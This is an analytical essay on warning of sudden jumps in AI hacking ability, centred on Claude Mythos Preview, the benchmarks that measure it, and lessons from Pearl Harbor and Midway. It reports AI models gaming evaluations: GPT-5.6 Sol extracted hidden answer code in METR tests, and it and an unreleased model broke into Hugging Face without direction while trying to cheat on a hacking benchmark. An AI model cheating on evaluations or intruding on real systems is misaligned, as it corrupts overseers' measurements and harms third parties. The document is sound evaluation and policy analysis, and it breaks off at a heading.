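# Warning of sudden jumps in AI hacking ability: lessons from intelligence failures

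## What strategic warning is and why AI hacking ability became a test of it

Strategic warning is a judgement, given to people who can act on it, that a serious threat is developing, early enough for them to prepare. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that the AI company Anthropic was privately warning top American officials that an unreleased model, then branded Mythos, made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Anthropic announced the model publicly on 7 April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as able to surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company restricted access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. Many policymakers were unprepared. That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street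 leaders for what Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) called an urgent meeting. Nine days later, at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) found "far more questions than answers".

Some of the evidence had been public for months. At the end of 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observed that advanced AI systems were finding many previously unknown software flaws, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. Around the same time Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI agents against about 30 targets, though Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that the tools were fairly crude and only a few intrusions succeeded. In Otto's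 (2026) *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, three well-known security figures said on 27 March that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them.

Evidence about Mythos itself was much newer. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, according to its *System Card* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, says Axios dated the briefings to at least a month before 10 April, but the Axios report of 29 March gives no starting date. At best, then, a few officials had a few weeks' notice. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued that the episode justified an "AI threat fusion center", an office that pools information from many sources. Scholars of intelligence have asked for some sixty years why governments are caught out when evidence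 was there to find, and their work offers a way to examine what happened.

### The stages of a warning

For a warning to work, evidence of the threat has to exist, and someone has to collect it, interpret it and communicate the result. The people in charge then have to believe it and act. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The making of an intelligence failure*, David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, splits interpretation into explaining what is going on and estimating what may happen next. He also adds a step after the report, in which intelligence officers make sure that leaders have understood a message they may not like.

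Failure at any one stage is enough to produce surprise. In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden seal. Security staff X-rayed it but missed a cavity inside that let Soviet listeners recover conversations in the ambassador's office for seven years. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence had signs of Egyptian mobilisation but discounted an attack because he thought Egypt could not win without new Soviet aircraft and air defences. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers stopped intelligence agencies and domestic police from sharing information in time (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*). American and British officials published specific warnings of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but their French and German counterparts and President Zelensky did not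 fully accept them. In a 1990 estimate, American analysts correctly predicted the violent break-up of Yugoslavia, with no apparent effect on policy (Gomez, 2025, *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*).

Journalists and politicians tend to call all such cases intelligence failures. Gomez, who spent 20 years in the American intelligence community, finds no agreed definition of that phrase and objects that people who use it blame analysts for policymakers' decisions, since policymakers are free to disregard an assessment. Langan Riekhof and Lin add that the label helps policymakers deflect blame for their own inaction. The more neutral term "warning failure" means a harmful surprise that happens because people lacked the evidence, misread it, did not pass it on or did not act on it.

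A good warning also doesn't have to say exactly when something will happen. In a 1962 estimate, American analysts wrongly judged that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba. They also advised continued surveillance in case it did, and American intelligence later detected the missiles. Gomez uses the case to show how one document can count as both a failure and a success. The case also shows that a government can recover from a mistaken forecast if it keeps collecting intelligence.

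### Surprise at an attack and surprise at a capability

The best-known studies of surprise concern attacks, above all Pearl Harbor. To warn of an attack, an analyst has to work out what an opponent intends, and where and when it will strike. A surprise capability is a different problem. Somebody turns out to be able to do something that planners had thought impossible or years away, and it may not have harmed anyone yet. India's 1998 nuclear tests and Mythos Preview are both examples. The Cuban missiles fall somewhere between the two kinds of surprise. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that Washington knew the missiles existed but was shocked that Moscow dared to move them within range.

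The useful evidence differs too. Troop movements and intercepted orders may reveal an attack, whereas Langan Riekhof and Lin expect early signs of a new technology to be mostly public, in academic papers, patents and commercial activity, and the work to be in sorting through them. A capability can also become known before anyone uses it to do damage, which leaves some lead time, the time between a warning and the point when the threat can do harm.

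Langan Riekhof and Lin, writing for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University in May 2026, propose the term "strategic technological surprise" for cases of this kind. They mean a technological development that upsets "core planning assumptions" in a large and unexpected way, changes a field of strategic importance, and so calls for a major response. It must surprise a decision-maker responsible for policy on the matter, not just experts. Decision-makers can be surprised even after a warning, perhaps because it came too early or described something that seemed improbable. The main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model shocked American policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers, who had been following Chinese publications. The policymakers had not been talking to those researchers often enough.

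Mythos Preview fairly easily meets the requirement of a major response. By early May the White House was weighing rules on the release of new models. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* describes Bessent steering the administration away from a hands-off approach and helping to shape an executive order.

Whether the model broke a planning assumption is harder to settle. The obvious candidate is the belief that defenders have time. Emanuel Salmona, a security executive whom Nolan interviewed, explained that most security teams count on some time passing before an attacker finds a flaw, and more before the attacker can use it. Relying on those delays, organisations have commonly taken weeks or months to install a patch. In April Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, raised the possibility that Anthropic had discovered how to "crack the whole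 cyber risk world open", according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. By 20 May, however, Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) described a more measured mood among security specialists, some of whom thought the wider reaction overblown.

The security firm AISLE reported that freely downloadable models could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized, although its researchers already knew which pieces of code to show them. This finding is an argument for calm, but if these models really were that close to Anthropic's in ability, the assumption had begun to fail before April and officials noticed late.

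The definition depends on how policymakers react, so whether a surprise counts as strategic is to some extent their choice, a weakness that Langan Riekhof and Lin partly concede. An overreaction to an exaggerated warning could satisfy the response requirement, while a real danger that a government failed to react to might not. Urgent meetings are therefore weak evidence of what a model can do, which has to be measured.

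### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the tests that measure them

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical account by Anthropic's own testers, describes a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens a system's security, in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg numbers the slices that make up each video frame, but it also uses the number 65,535 to mark positions that belong to no slice. Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so nobody noticed the overlap for 16 years. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is number 65,535. The program cannot distinguish that slice from the marker, so it writes data where it should not and crashes.

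A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's own developers do not yet know about. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and finding a vulnerability does not guarantee an exploit. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit for anything worse than a crash. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview found several vulnerabilities and chained them into an exploit that turned ordinary user access into complete control of the machine. Historically, attackers have exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security, partly because writing exploits takes experts time. A model that writes exploits as well as finding flaws therefore matters more for warning, because it removes that limit on attackers instead of only adding to a long list of known flaws.

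The simplest common test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking exercise in which the player proves success by retrieving a hidden string. A beginner's version might be a small website whose login page mishandles certain input, so anyone who spots the flaw can read the string off the server. Cybench, a public benchmark, contains 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions.

Tasks like these test skills in isolation, while a real intrusion may need dozens of steps across many machines. Evaluators therefore use cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent must carry out an attack of many steps. The British government's AI Security Institute built one called The Last Ones. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the range's 32-step attack on a corporate network, which runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover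 and would take a human about 20 hours. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

A time horizon summarizes a model's results on many tasks as the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. To calculate it, the AI Security Institute gives every task a human completion time, from timed experts for over a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. It then uses the model's success rates to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed, for example, 80% of the time. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That figure applies to similar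 tasks and to a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It would be shorter at a 95% success rate.

### How AI differs from the classic cases

An intelligence service watching a hostile army looks for a plan, but there may be no enemy plan behind a rise in AI hacking ability. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that technological disruptions can occur without human intention. They call deception the easiest way to achieve surprise, but it need not play any part in the rise itself. Criminals and states will still have plans for such models, and a rival developer may well hide its progress, but an analyst who waits for signs of hostile intent could miss the rise altogether.

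The developer may not know either. Omand borrows a distinction from R. V. Jones, a founder of scientific intelligence in the Second World War. Secrets are facts that an adversary hides and a good enough spy could in principle obtain, while mysteries are matters whose key facts do not exist yet. The hacking ability of a model still in training is nearer to a mystery, and after training it stays unknown until somebody tests for it. Anthropic's account fits this. Early signs in training pointed to general abilities so strong that the company held a 24-hour internal review before wide use by its staff, but it describes the leap in hacking skill as something its testing demonstrated. Even after that testing, measured performance changed when the AI Security Institute received a newer version of the same model, which completed a second cyber range that the earlier version had failed. A spy inside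 the company in January might have found little information about the model's hacking ability, because collecting intelligence in this field means running experiments.

So the first to warn will usually be the company that built the system. Unlike an intelligence agency, Anthropic had a product to sell, and some analysts dismissed the restricted release as marketing. Outsiders could not easily check, because over 99% of the flaws remained unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. The company instead published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of hidden documents that will let readers confirm later that it held them at the time. The AI Security Institute's tests independently supported the claim of a real advance, though not every claim about its consequences. The government was also hearing the warning from a company it had just shut out. In March 2026 the Defense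 Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and President Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology.

Finally, AI hacking ability also helps defenders, unlike an enemy's armoured division. The improvements that make a model better at exploiting flaws also make it better at patching them, which is why Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start. People who accept the warning can therefore still disagree about how to respond. Nolan reports that some security experts and open-source developers favoured the opposite of Anthropic's policy, releasing the model so that every defender could use it. European governments had been warned but mostly had no access to the model.

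Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They cite fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes, which helped attackers when they first appeared and are now a standard part of defence. The precedent is reasonable, though it comes from a company with an interest in its being right, and they also expect that the transition may be "tumultuous". Just Security doubts that the approach would work for other dangerous AI abilities, because the tools used to attack may not also be useful for repair.

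## Whether AI hacking ability jumped in 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it described "a leap" in the ability of AI models to find and exploit software flaws. Two months later, Chris Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that the new models' hacking skills followed "a longstanding trendline" and should not have come as a surprise. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, and testified on its behalf. If he is right, an analyst who extended the trend in 2025 could have given the warning, but if Anthropic is right, that analyst would have predicted a much weaker model than Mythos Preview.

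For warning purposes, a jump is a rise in ability clearly larger than the previous trend predicted for that date. A chart can look much the same if models improve steadily until whole attacks begin to work. Scores may also rise because evaluators changed the test or spent more on running the model, while its underlying ability changed little.

### How steady progress can look sudden

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in the AI Security Institute's range The Last Ones, and a single failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, will finish the attack about 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 95% per step it will finish about 19% of the time, and at 99% about 72%. An evaluator who recorded only finished attacks would see the success rate rise from about 3% to 72%, although the success rate at each step rose by only nine percentage points.

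Researchers have debated this effect in language models generally. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lacked and larger ones had, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. For example, if a test gives no credit for a long sum with one wrong digit, a model that is slowly getting more digits right will appear to learn arithmetic all at once. When they scored the same answers with partial credit, the improvement usually looked gradual.

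Hacking tests now often give partial credit. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports the average number of steps a model completes as well as the number of finished attacks. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and scores models on 16 stages on the way to full control. But partial credit can hide a threshold, just as all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate one. UK AISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench but never reached arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any command. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

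Attackers care about finished attacks, so a threshold of this kind does change the danger. Such a threshold is also easier to foresee than a break in the trend, if someone has been tracking success on the individual steps.

### Rises that come from budgets and scoring

The same model can look far more capable when evaluators let it use more tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm. The study estimated that, with two million tokens per task, the model had even odds of success on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With ten million, the estimate rose to 10.5 hours. At the rate of progress Lyptus estimates, a gain of that size would normally take about ten months.

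Scoring rules can matter even more. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. UK AISI has found cheating in all of its own hacking evaluations, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

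A model's measured hacking performance also depends on the software that feeds it information and carries out its commands. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AgentFlow, a project in which an automated search for better software of this kind contributed much of an open-weight model's measured hacking performance. A chart that combines results from different budgets, scoring rules and surrounding software could therefore show a jump that did not come from the models themselves.

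The AI Security Institute tries to prevent this by measuring its time horizons under fixed conditions, with simple surrounding software and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. That is low compared with the up to 100 million tokens it allows on its cyber ranges. The cap limits recent models most, because they gain more than older ones from extra tokens. A jump that appears under the cap is therefore unlikely to result from using more tokens, and the cap may well make it look smaller.

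### Time horizons and the earlier trend

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared.

Some of that apparent acceleration may come from how it was estimated. In June 2025, Peters (2025) had already estimated a doubling time of roughly five months, using five benchmarks and giving each model one attempt per task. The best models then had a time horizon of only six minutes at 50% success. Lyptus later used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, and found doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. The newest models in that study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, came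 before Mythos Preview, so the study cannot show whether Mythos broke the trend.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, and the institute estimated its time horizon for 80% success at 16 minutes. By a rough calculation from that figure, the trend implied a horizon of about 28 minutes by early April 2026 if horizons doubled every eight months, or about 40 minutes if they doubled every 4.7 months.

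The institute's suite contains six tasks that it estimates would take an expert at least eight hours, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the token cap. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April, completed five of them on every attempt within the cap, and the sixth every time once the institute removed the cap. Eight hours is 12 times the higher prediction. If the length of tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months, they would have needed about another 17 months to reach eight hours.

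The true gap is probably smaller than that. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* places Sonnet 4.5 below the hacking frontier of its day, so a line drawn through the leading models would start higher. Still, doubling the starting point only raises the prediction to 80 minutes. A more serious problem is that the result depends on six tasks, for which the institute has few human timings. Some tasks are slow for people but easy for a model, and a few of those among the six would inflate the result. The models also hardly ever failed, so the institute cannot tell where their limit is, and its upper error bars are very wide.

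The earlier trend, by contrast, looks fairly firm. When the institute recalculated it leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In May the institute wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both of its estimates, but that it could not say whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. In July it counted them among the largest jumps since it began testing in 2023. The six long tasks are too few to determine the size of the break, but the institute's time estimates for those tasks would have to be wrong by a factor of six or more for there to have been no break.

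### What the simulated networks add

The AI Security Institute tested both versions of Mythos Preview on the cyber ranges, which provide a separate check. The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

| Model | Average steps of 32 in The Last Ones | Complete attacks | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
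| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 of 10, in a later account 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | not stated | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Best American models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | not stated |

The rise from no complete attacks to three in ten partly reflects the effect of multiplying the success probabilities of many steps. If the first failure ends a run and all steps are equally hard, an average of 16 steps corresponds to about 95% success per step, and an average of 22 to nearly 98%. On those assumptions, Opus 4.6 should have finished about two runs in ten, and the first version of Mythos Preview between four and five. Both did somewhat worse, presumably because some steps are harder than others and models tend to get stuck at particular ones.

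Results on isolated tasks also suggest a less abrupt change. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on the institute's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4. The institute described "continued improvement" on such tasks and used "significant" only for the simulated attacks.

The results on the ranges nevertheless offer some support for a break from the trend. The implied chance of failing at any given step roughly halved between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A model that fails half as often can work for about twice as long before something goes wrong, so this is comparable to one doubling of the time horizon. The improvement came two months after the release of Opus 4.6, while a doubling on the trend takes nearly five months.

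These numbers are rough because each model had only ten runs. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of completing the attack, their totals would still differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, so its improvement is less likely to be due to chance.

### A combined index and the case for "on trend"

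The research group Epoch AI attempted a broader comparison in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. Scores on the index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (90% interval: one to five months).

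The index also helps explain why many people thought the two models were equal. Early comparisons used the first version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and relied on tests that both models had nearly saturated. Newer and harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench, showed a difference between them.

Epoch AI's method has weaknesses. It read several scores off published charts and took others from the developers' own documents. For ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws, it had to assume how many a perfect attacker could exploit, although the result changes little under other reasonable assumptions. Much of the improvement comes from four sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the British cyber ranges, and a test of financial contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that Anthropic designed. The break therefore depends heavily on a few hard tests rather than evenly on all fifteen. But all-or-nothing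 scoring cannot explain why Mythos Preview stood out on ExploitBench and the ranges, because Epoch AI scores both with partial credit.

Meserole used different evidence, mainly SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in existing software. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%. Mythos Preview scored 93%, which Meserole called only slightly above the projection.

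This is a poor test of the claim. SWE-bench Verified measures programming, and a model can be good at repairing software without being able to break into it. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so even a perfect model could have beaten the projection of 87% by only 13 points. The rise from 80% to 93% means that failures fell by almost two-thirds.

The testimony includes some hacking results: a flaw that an AI system found in the SQLite database in 2024, 15 zero-days that researchers at Berkeley found in 2025, and about 20 from Google's Big Sleep project that summer. These counts come from separate projects with their own budgets and targets, so they show that AI hacking ability was improving, but not how fast. They also all involve finding flaws rather than exploiting them. Meserole mentions that Mythos Preview completed every task in Cybench, and later warns that many public hacking benchmarks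 are close to saturation, but he cites none of the harder exploit benchmarks on which the model stood out.

Meserole has a better case on general software ability. The AI Security Institute calculated from METR's data that time horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to four months. Epoch AI likewise fits a straight line to its index of general capability from September 2024 onwards. Anyone who followed progress in programming would have expected a model quite like Mythos Preview, except for its skill with exploits.

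The two findings are compatible. A working exploit for a modern browser or operating system depends on a long series of steps all succeeding, so a modest gain in general reliability could produce a much larger gain in finished exploits. That would fit Anthropic's account that the skill emerged without specific training. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the partial-credit results suggest it is incomplete.

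### Why exploits show the rise more clearly than discoveries

In an exploit benchmark, the evaluator describes a known flaw to the model and checks whether the model's exploit works. Every model faces the same flaws, and the result is hard to dispute. Epoch AI could not find a comparable test of finding flaws in source code that leading models had yet to saturate.

People have therefore turned to the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs), in which software makers and security researchers record flaws. Epoch AI follows 21 large software makers and open-source projects, which published around 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity in June 2026 and around 2,500 in July. Their monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* also covers every organisation that reports to the catalogue. Across all of them, flaws of high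 or critical severity rose from 1,245 in November 2025 to 7,995 in November 2026.

The number of published flaws depends on more than the finders' skill. For example, when the Linux project began assigning its own CVE numbers in 2024, it started to record thousands of fixes that it had already made, and the totals rose. The counts also use publication dates, so a surge may appear weeks or months after the discoveries.

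It is unclear when the surge began. In *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, Poleg looks at twenty companies and finds a rise already under way in February. Mythos Preview is very unlikely to have caused that rise, since Anthropic only began using it internally on 24 February. In the figures for all organisations, however, serious flaws fell slightly in February and first rose sharply in March, when Anthropic was already using the model to look for bugs.

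Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* is sceptical of attempts to find AI's effect in counts of published flaws. It found that only 24 of the 100 organisations that publish the most flaws had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months. It also dates an earlier acceleration in the overall count to October 2022, and criticises analysts who pick a set of organisations, add their counts together and announce an AI spike. That criticism applies less to Epoch AI's totals, which cover all organisations and also rose steeply. But the paper's finding that the increase is concentrated in a minority of organisations is important, because if better models were the only cause, one would expect the increase to be spread more widely.

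Spending is the largest confounder. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI started a similar effort. Defenders who search much harder will find more flaws even with an old model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that AI had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, but it credited leading models in general, including OpenAI's. Isolating the effect of Mythos Preview would require running it and an older model on the same unfamiliar code with the same budget.

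One smaller piece of evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners over their code before they received results from Mythos Preview. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the older tools had caught nearly everything Mythos could, though such heavily checked code may have had little left for any tool to find.

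The other piece of evidence, AISLE's result with freely downloadable models, is weaker because those models did not have to search for the flaws.

Epoch AI concludes that the improvement in discovery is probably in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both are connected to exploit writing, since a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. This saves a great deal of human checking, which may explain some of the increase in recorded flaws. The CVE counts are weak evidence for a jump in the ability to find flaws, and the evidence for a jump in 2026 comes mainly from exploits and multi-step attacks.

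### Whether later models kept up the pace

The next model in Anthropic's series, Claude Mythos 5, appeared in June and was only a modest advance. It scored 37% on CyScenarioBench, the security firm Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a bigger step for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published on 22 July, places both GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos far above the old trend. UK AISI and CAISI found that the best American models were by then averaging 28.5 steps in The Last Ones, which means better than 99% success per step on the simple assumptions used earlier. Mythos Preview is harder to treat as a fluke now that a second developer has produced a result well above the trend.

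The title of Epoch AI's article refers to an incident that OpenAI had disclosed the day before. GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. No human directed the attack, which used at least three previously unknown flaws. The models broke into a real company's system, so the skills that the benchmarks measured were clearly of some use outside them.

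OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then brought another large rise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also scored 59% on CyScenarioBench, about twice Mythos Preview's score in April. But neither OpenAI model solved any challenge in FrontierCyber's top category, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, compared with 51% for its predecessor.

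Hacking ability therefore continued to rise quickly after April, but these results do not show whether the rate of progress had changed. Irregular compared only two models from one company, which is too few to establish a trend, and the AI Security Institute's time-horizon tasks had become too easy to measure one. The evidence fits a permanently steeper trend about as well as it fits a single jump in the spring of 2026 followed by a return to the earlier, already rapid rate. The difference matters to forecasters because a forecast based on the old trend would stay wrong by about the same number of months after a single jump, but its error would grow with every new model if the trend had steepened.

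## How signals are lost in noise and fixed assumptions

Most of the measurements that reveal the 2026 jump came after Anthropic's announcement. Before it, an analyst had to decide which parts of the scattered and uneven evidence mattered. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic study of that difficulty. Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, relied heavily on the 39 volumes of evidence that Congress published on Japan's attack of 7 December 1941. In her terms, a signal is evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it.

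### What American officials knew before Pearl Harbor

By late 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's main diplomatic cipher, usually within hours. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, described several of the messages in a 1991 article on HistoryNet. On 5 November Tokyo told its ambassadors in Washington that it would submit an "absolutely final proposal" if talks stalled, and the Americans read the message the same day. On 15 November Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to report on ships in harbour twice a week. Another message told the consulate to divide the anchorage into smaller areas so that it could report ships' positions more precisely.

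In January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, passed on a Peruvian diplomat's claim that Japan would attempt a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble broke out. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, the Americans had no adequate sources in Japan to check the claim. Days before the attack, naval intelligence in Hawaii told Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet, that it did not know where four Japanese aircraft carriers were.

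Nobody saw all of this information. To protect the codebreaking, clerks typed only 14 copies of the most important messages. Intelligence officers carried them in locked briefcases to a handful of senior officials, then took them back and burned them. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes Wohlstetter's finding that these readers had no time to study the messages critically, and that each assumed the others would interpret them the same way. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) describes a similar problem in Washington and Hawaii, where everyone seemed to think someone else had the big picture.

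There was a lot of noise. Codebreakers solved and translated 50 to 75 messages a day. Between August and the attack, 20 messages concerned ship movements in Hawaii, but 59 concerned the Philippines, and others covered the Panama Canal, San Francisco, San Diego and Seattle. Warnings to commanders in the Pacific variously mentioned Siberia, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal, according to History News Network's *Could 9-11 Have Been Predicted?* (2002). There had already been three alerts that year, in June, July and October. Even the missing carriers could be explained innocently, because their radio traffic had also disappeared in February and July, when American analysts correctly guessed that they were in home waters.

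The Americans expected war. On 27 November the Navy sent its commanders a "war warning" that listed the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets. Japan attacked the first two on the first day of the war and Borneo about a week later. The forecast was good except that it left out Hawaii.

After 7 December, an investigator could pick out the messages about Honolulu and set aside those about Panama, but beforehand they looked much alike. To update the odds of an event, an analyst multiplies them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. If an analyst saw a 10% chance of an attack on Hawaii, or odds of one to nine, a message four times as likely before such an attack as otherwise would raise the chance to about 31%. But Tokyo was asking about ships in many ports, so it would probably have asked about Honolulu even if it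 planned to attack only the Philippines. The messages about Honolulu should therefore have moved the estimate very little.

### Levite's objection and the comparison with Midway

Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar, argued in the late 1980s that Wohlstetter had misdiagnosed the problem. He thought the Americans had too few good signals in 1941, so better sorting would not have produced a warning. He contrasted Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when the Americans had much better intelligence and were ready for the attack.

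Kahn concludes that Wohlstetter was wrong and that there were "no true signals". Diplomatic messages could not reveal the plan because Japan never told its diplomats about it. The main naval code was a likelier source, but by December 1941 the Americans understood only 10 to 15% of each message. The strike force kept radio silence. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, reached a similar view in a 2013 book. According to Burkett (2017), in *Constructing Cassandra*, Dahl blames a failure to collect specific intelligence, both at Pearl Harbor and before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

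By May 1942 American codebreakers could read enough of Japan's naval code to see that Japan was preparing to attack a place it called "AF". The team in Hawaii believed this was Midway, while some officers in Washington expected an attack elsewhere. To check, the team had the base at Midway announce by radio, in plain English, that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards a Japanese message reported that AF was short of water. American aircraft were waiting when the Japanese fleet attacked Midway, and they sank four of its carriers.

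Richard Betts, an American scholar who regards surprise as largely unavoidable, objected that Midway took place during a war. Nobody doubted that Japan would attack somewhere, and preparing for it did no diplomatic harm. Station HYPO adds that at Midway, unlike at Pearl Harbor, the intelligence staff knew whom to warn and the commander knew it was his job to respond. The two cases therefore differed in the quality of the signals, the state of war and the receptivity of commanders, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor mattered.

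Expectations also influence what evidence people collect. Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, thought the greater danger was "a poverty of expectations", a routine concern with a few familiar threats. If officials had taken the possibility of an attack on Hawaii seriously, they might have put more effort into breaking the naval code or flown more patrols. Kahn doubts that collecting more evidence would have been easy or certain to succeed.

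Levite and Kahn have the stronger case on Hawaii specifically. Grew's rumour named the right harbour, so "no true signals" is a slight exaggeration, but a commander could not have kept a fleet on alert indefinitely because of it. Wohlstetter better explains why so few people looked for firmer evidence.

### The Israeli "Concept" of 1973

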